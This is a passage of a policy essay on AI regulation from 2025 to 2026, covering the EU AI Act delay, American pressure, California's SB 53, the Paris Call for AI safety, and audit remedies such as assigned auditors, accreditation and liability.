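Both reasons are true, but they do not explain the timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be none, although the standards were already late. In November the Commission proposed a delay, in a package meant to cut the cost of digital rules for business. The late standards were a good reason to delay, and worry about European competitiveness probably made the Commission more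 willing to act on that reason.

In the same package, the Commission proposed that sellers who decide their tools are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules should no longer have to enter them in the EU database. New York's experience makes this look unwise, because outsiders would have been unable to tell whether a seller was exempt or ignoring the law. Member states' governments then argued for keeping the requirement. The Commission had separately given up on a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

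### American pressure

The United States has pressed Europe to loosen its rules. In April 2025 the American mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission opposing the code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told EU ministers that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium depended on the EU softening its digital regulation.

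Lutnick made that offer five days after the Commission proposed the AI delay, so the offer can't have caused the proposal, although the earlier threats may have contributed. Most of the American complaints were about other laws, on competition and online content.

Europe's delay of the AI Act does not look much like a race to the bottom. American and Chinese firms selling in Europe must also follow the Act, so the delay saves them as much trouble as it saves European firms. It also does nothing for a European firm selling in Brazil, where the Act never applied. If American pressure did play a part, Europe offered the delay to protect its steel and car exports.

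The closest example of loosening rules for competitive reasons comes from the United States. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and replaced it with one that aimed to strengthen American dominance in AI. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws in court. But reporting test results had cost the leading developers very little, so ending the requirement can hardly have made their products cheaper abroad.

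### Rules that got stricter

Other rules were tightened by governments in the same two years, sometimes by the same ones.

- The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.
- California passed a law in September 2025, known as SB 53, that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.
- South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, though with a grace period before any fines.
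- The Trump administration, which had scrapped Biden's reporting duty, forced Anthropic in June 2026 to withdraw two models.

California's lawmakers removed a requirement for yearly outside audits before they passed SB 53, so even a stricter law left the checking to the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company supported the law and argued for a stronger version. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that statement alongside criticism of a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

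In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and possibly an international body to oversee them, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The appeal does not require any country to test anything. Still, governments competing to loosen their rules would not normally ask one another for compulsory tests.

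### "Where appropriate"

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, with France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosting the talks. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

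The declaration commits all signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers' own promise on outside testing is narrower. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits an evaluator on its own terms could arguably keep this promise without changing anything.

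The declaration does not settle who picks the evaluators, who pays them or what happens after a bad result. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Official copies also differ on the agreed priorities. The version on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page includes "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it.

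The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which might contain test protocols and results. If they do, this could be useful because others could repeat some of the tests, and repeat tests caught the false readings in Gujarat.

### Remedies with a record elsewhere

People who want better AI audits mostly propose some mix of assigned auditors, pooled fees, accreditation and liability. Other industries have used all of these.

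Assigned auditors and pooled fees have the best evidence, because they were part of the package that removed most of the false passes in Gujarat. New York could copy this cheaply by charging employers a flat fee, drawing auditors at random and rerunning a fifth of the calculations from the raw data. But unlike Gujarat's regulator, which knew which plants had to be audited, New York's does not know which employers use scoring tools, so it would be assigning auditors only to the few that had come forward. The city would first have to make every large employer declare whether it uses such a tool and explain any exemption it claims.

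Evaluators are scarce for the most capable models. If only a handful of organisations can do the work, choosing one at random changes little. A pooled fund would still help, because an evaluator funded by the whole industry does not lose income by annoying one company.

Accreditation alone has a poor record. Accredited certifiers issued many of the ISO 9001 certificates that managers in China described as paperwork. Accreditation works better when the supervisor also rechecks the auditor's files. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded by fees on those companies and on stockbrokers. Some countries kept its inspectors out, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in America. Those the board could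 inspect more often warned that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors differ in other ways too, but this is stronger evidence than accreditation has in most fields. Even so, the audit firm BF Borgers worked under this system for years before regulators stopped it.

Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but even those powers don't always prevent failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

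Liability is the slowest of the four. TÜV Rheinland's case took more than a decade, and the model by Xu and colleagues suggests that holding the client liable does more good than holding the certifier liable. American courts have begun to move that way on hiring software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a jobseeker, Derek Mobley, sue the software company Workday on the theory that it acts as an agent for the employers who use its tools. In 2025 the judge allowed older applicants across the country to join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the court has not yet decided whether it does.

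New rules in Europe treat software as a product and make its maker liable for defects without proof of fault. The rules must apply from 9 December 2026. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects will have to rely on older laws and prove what the tool did.
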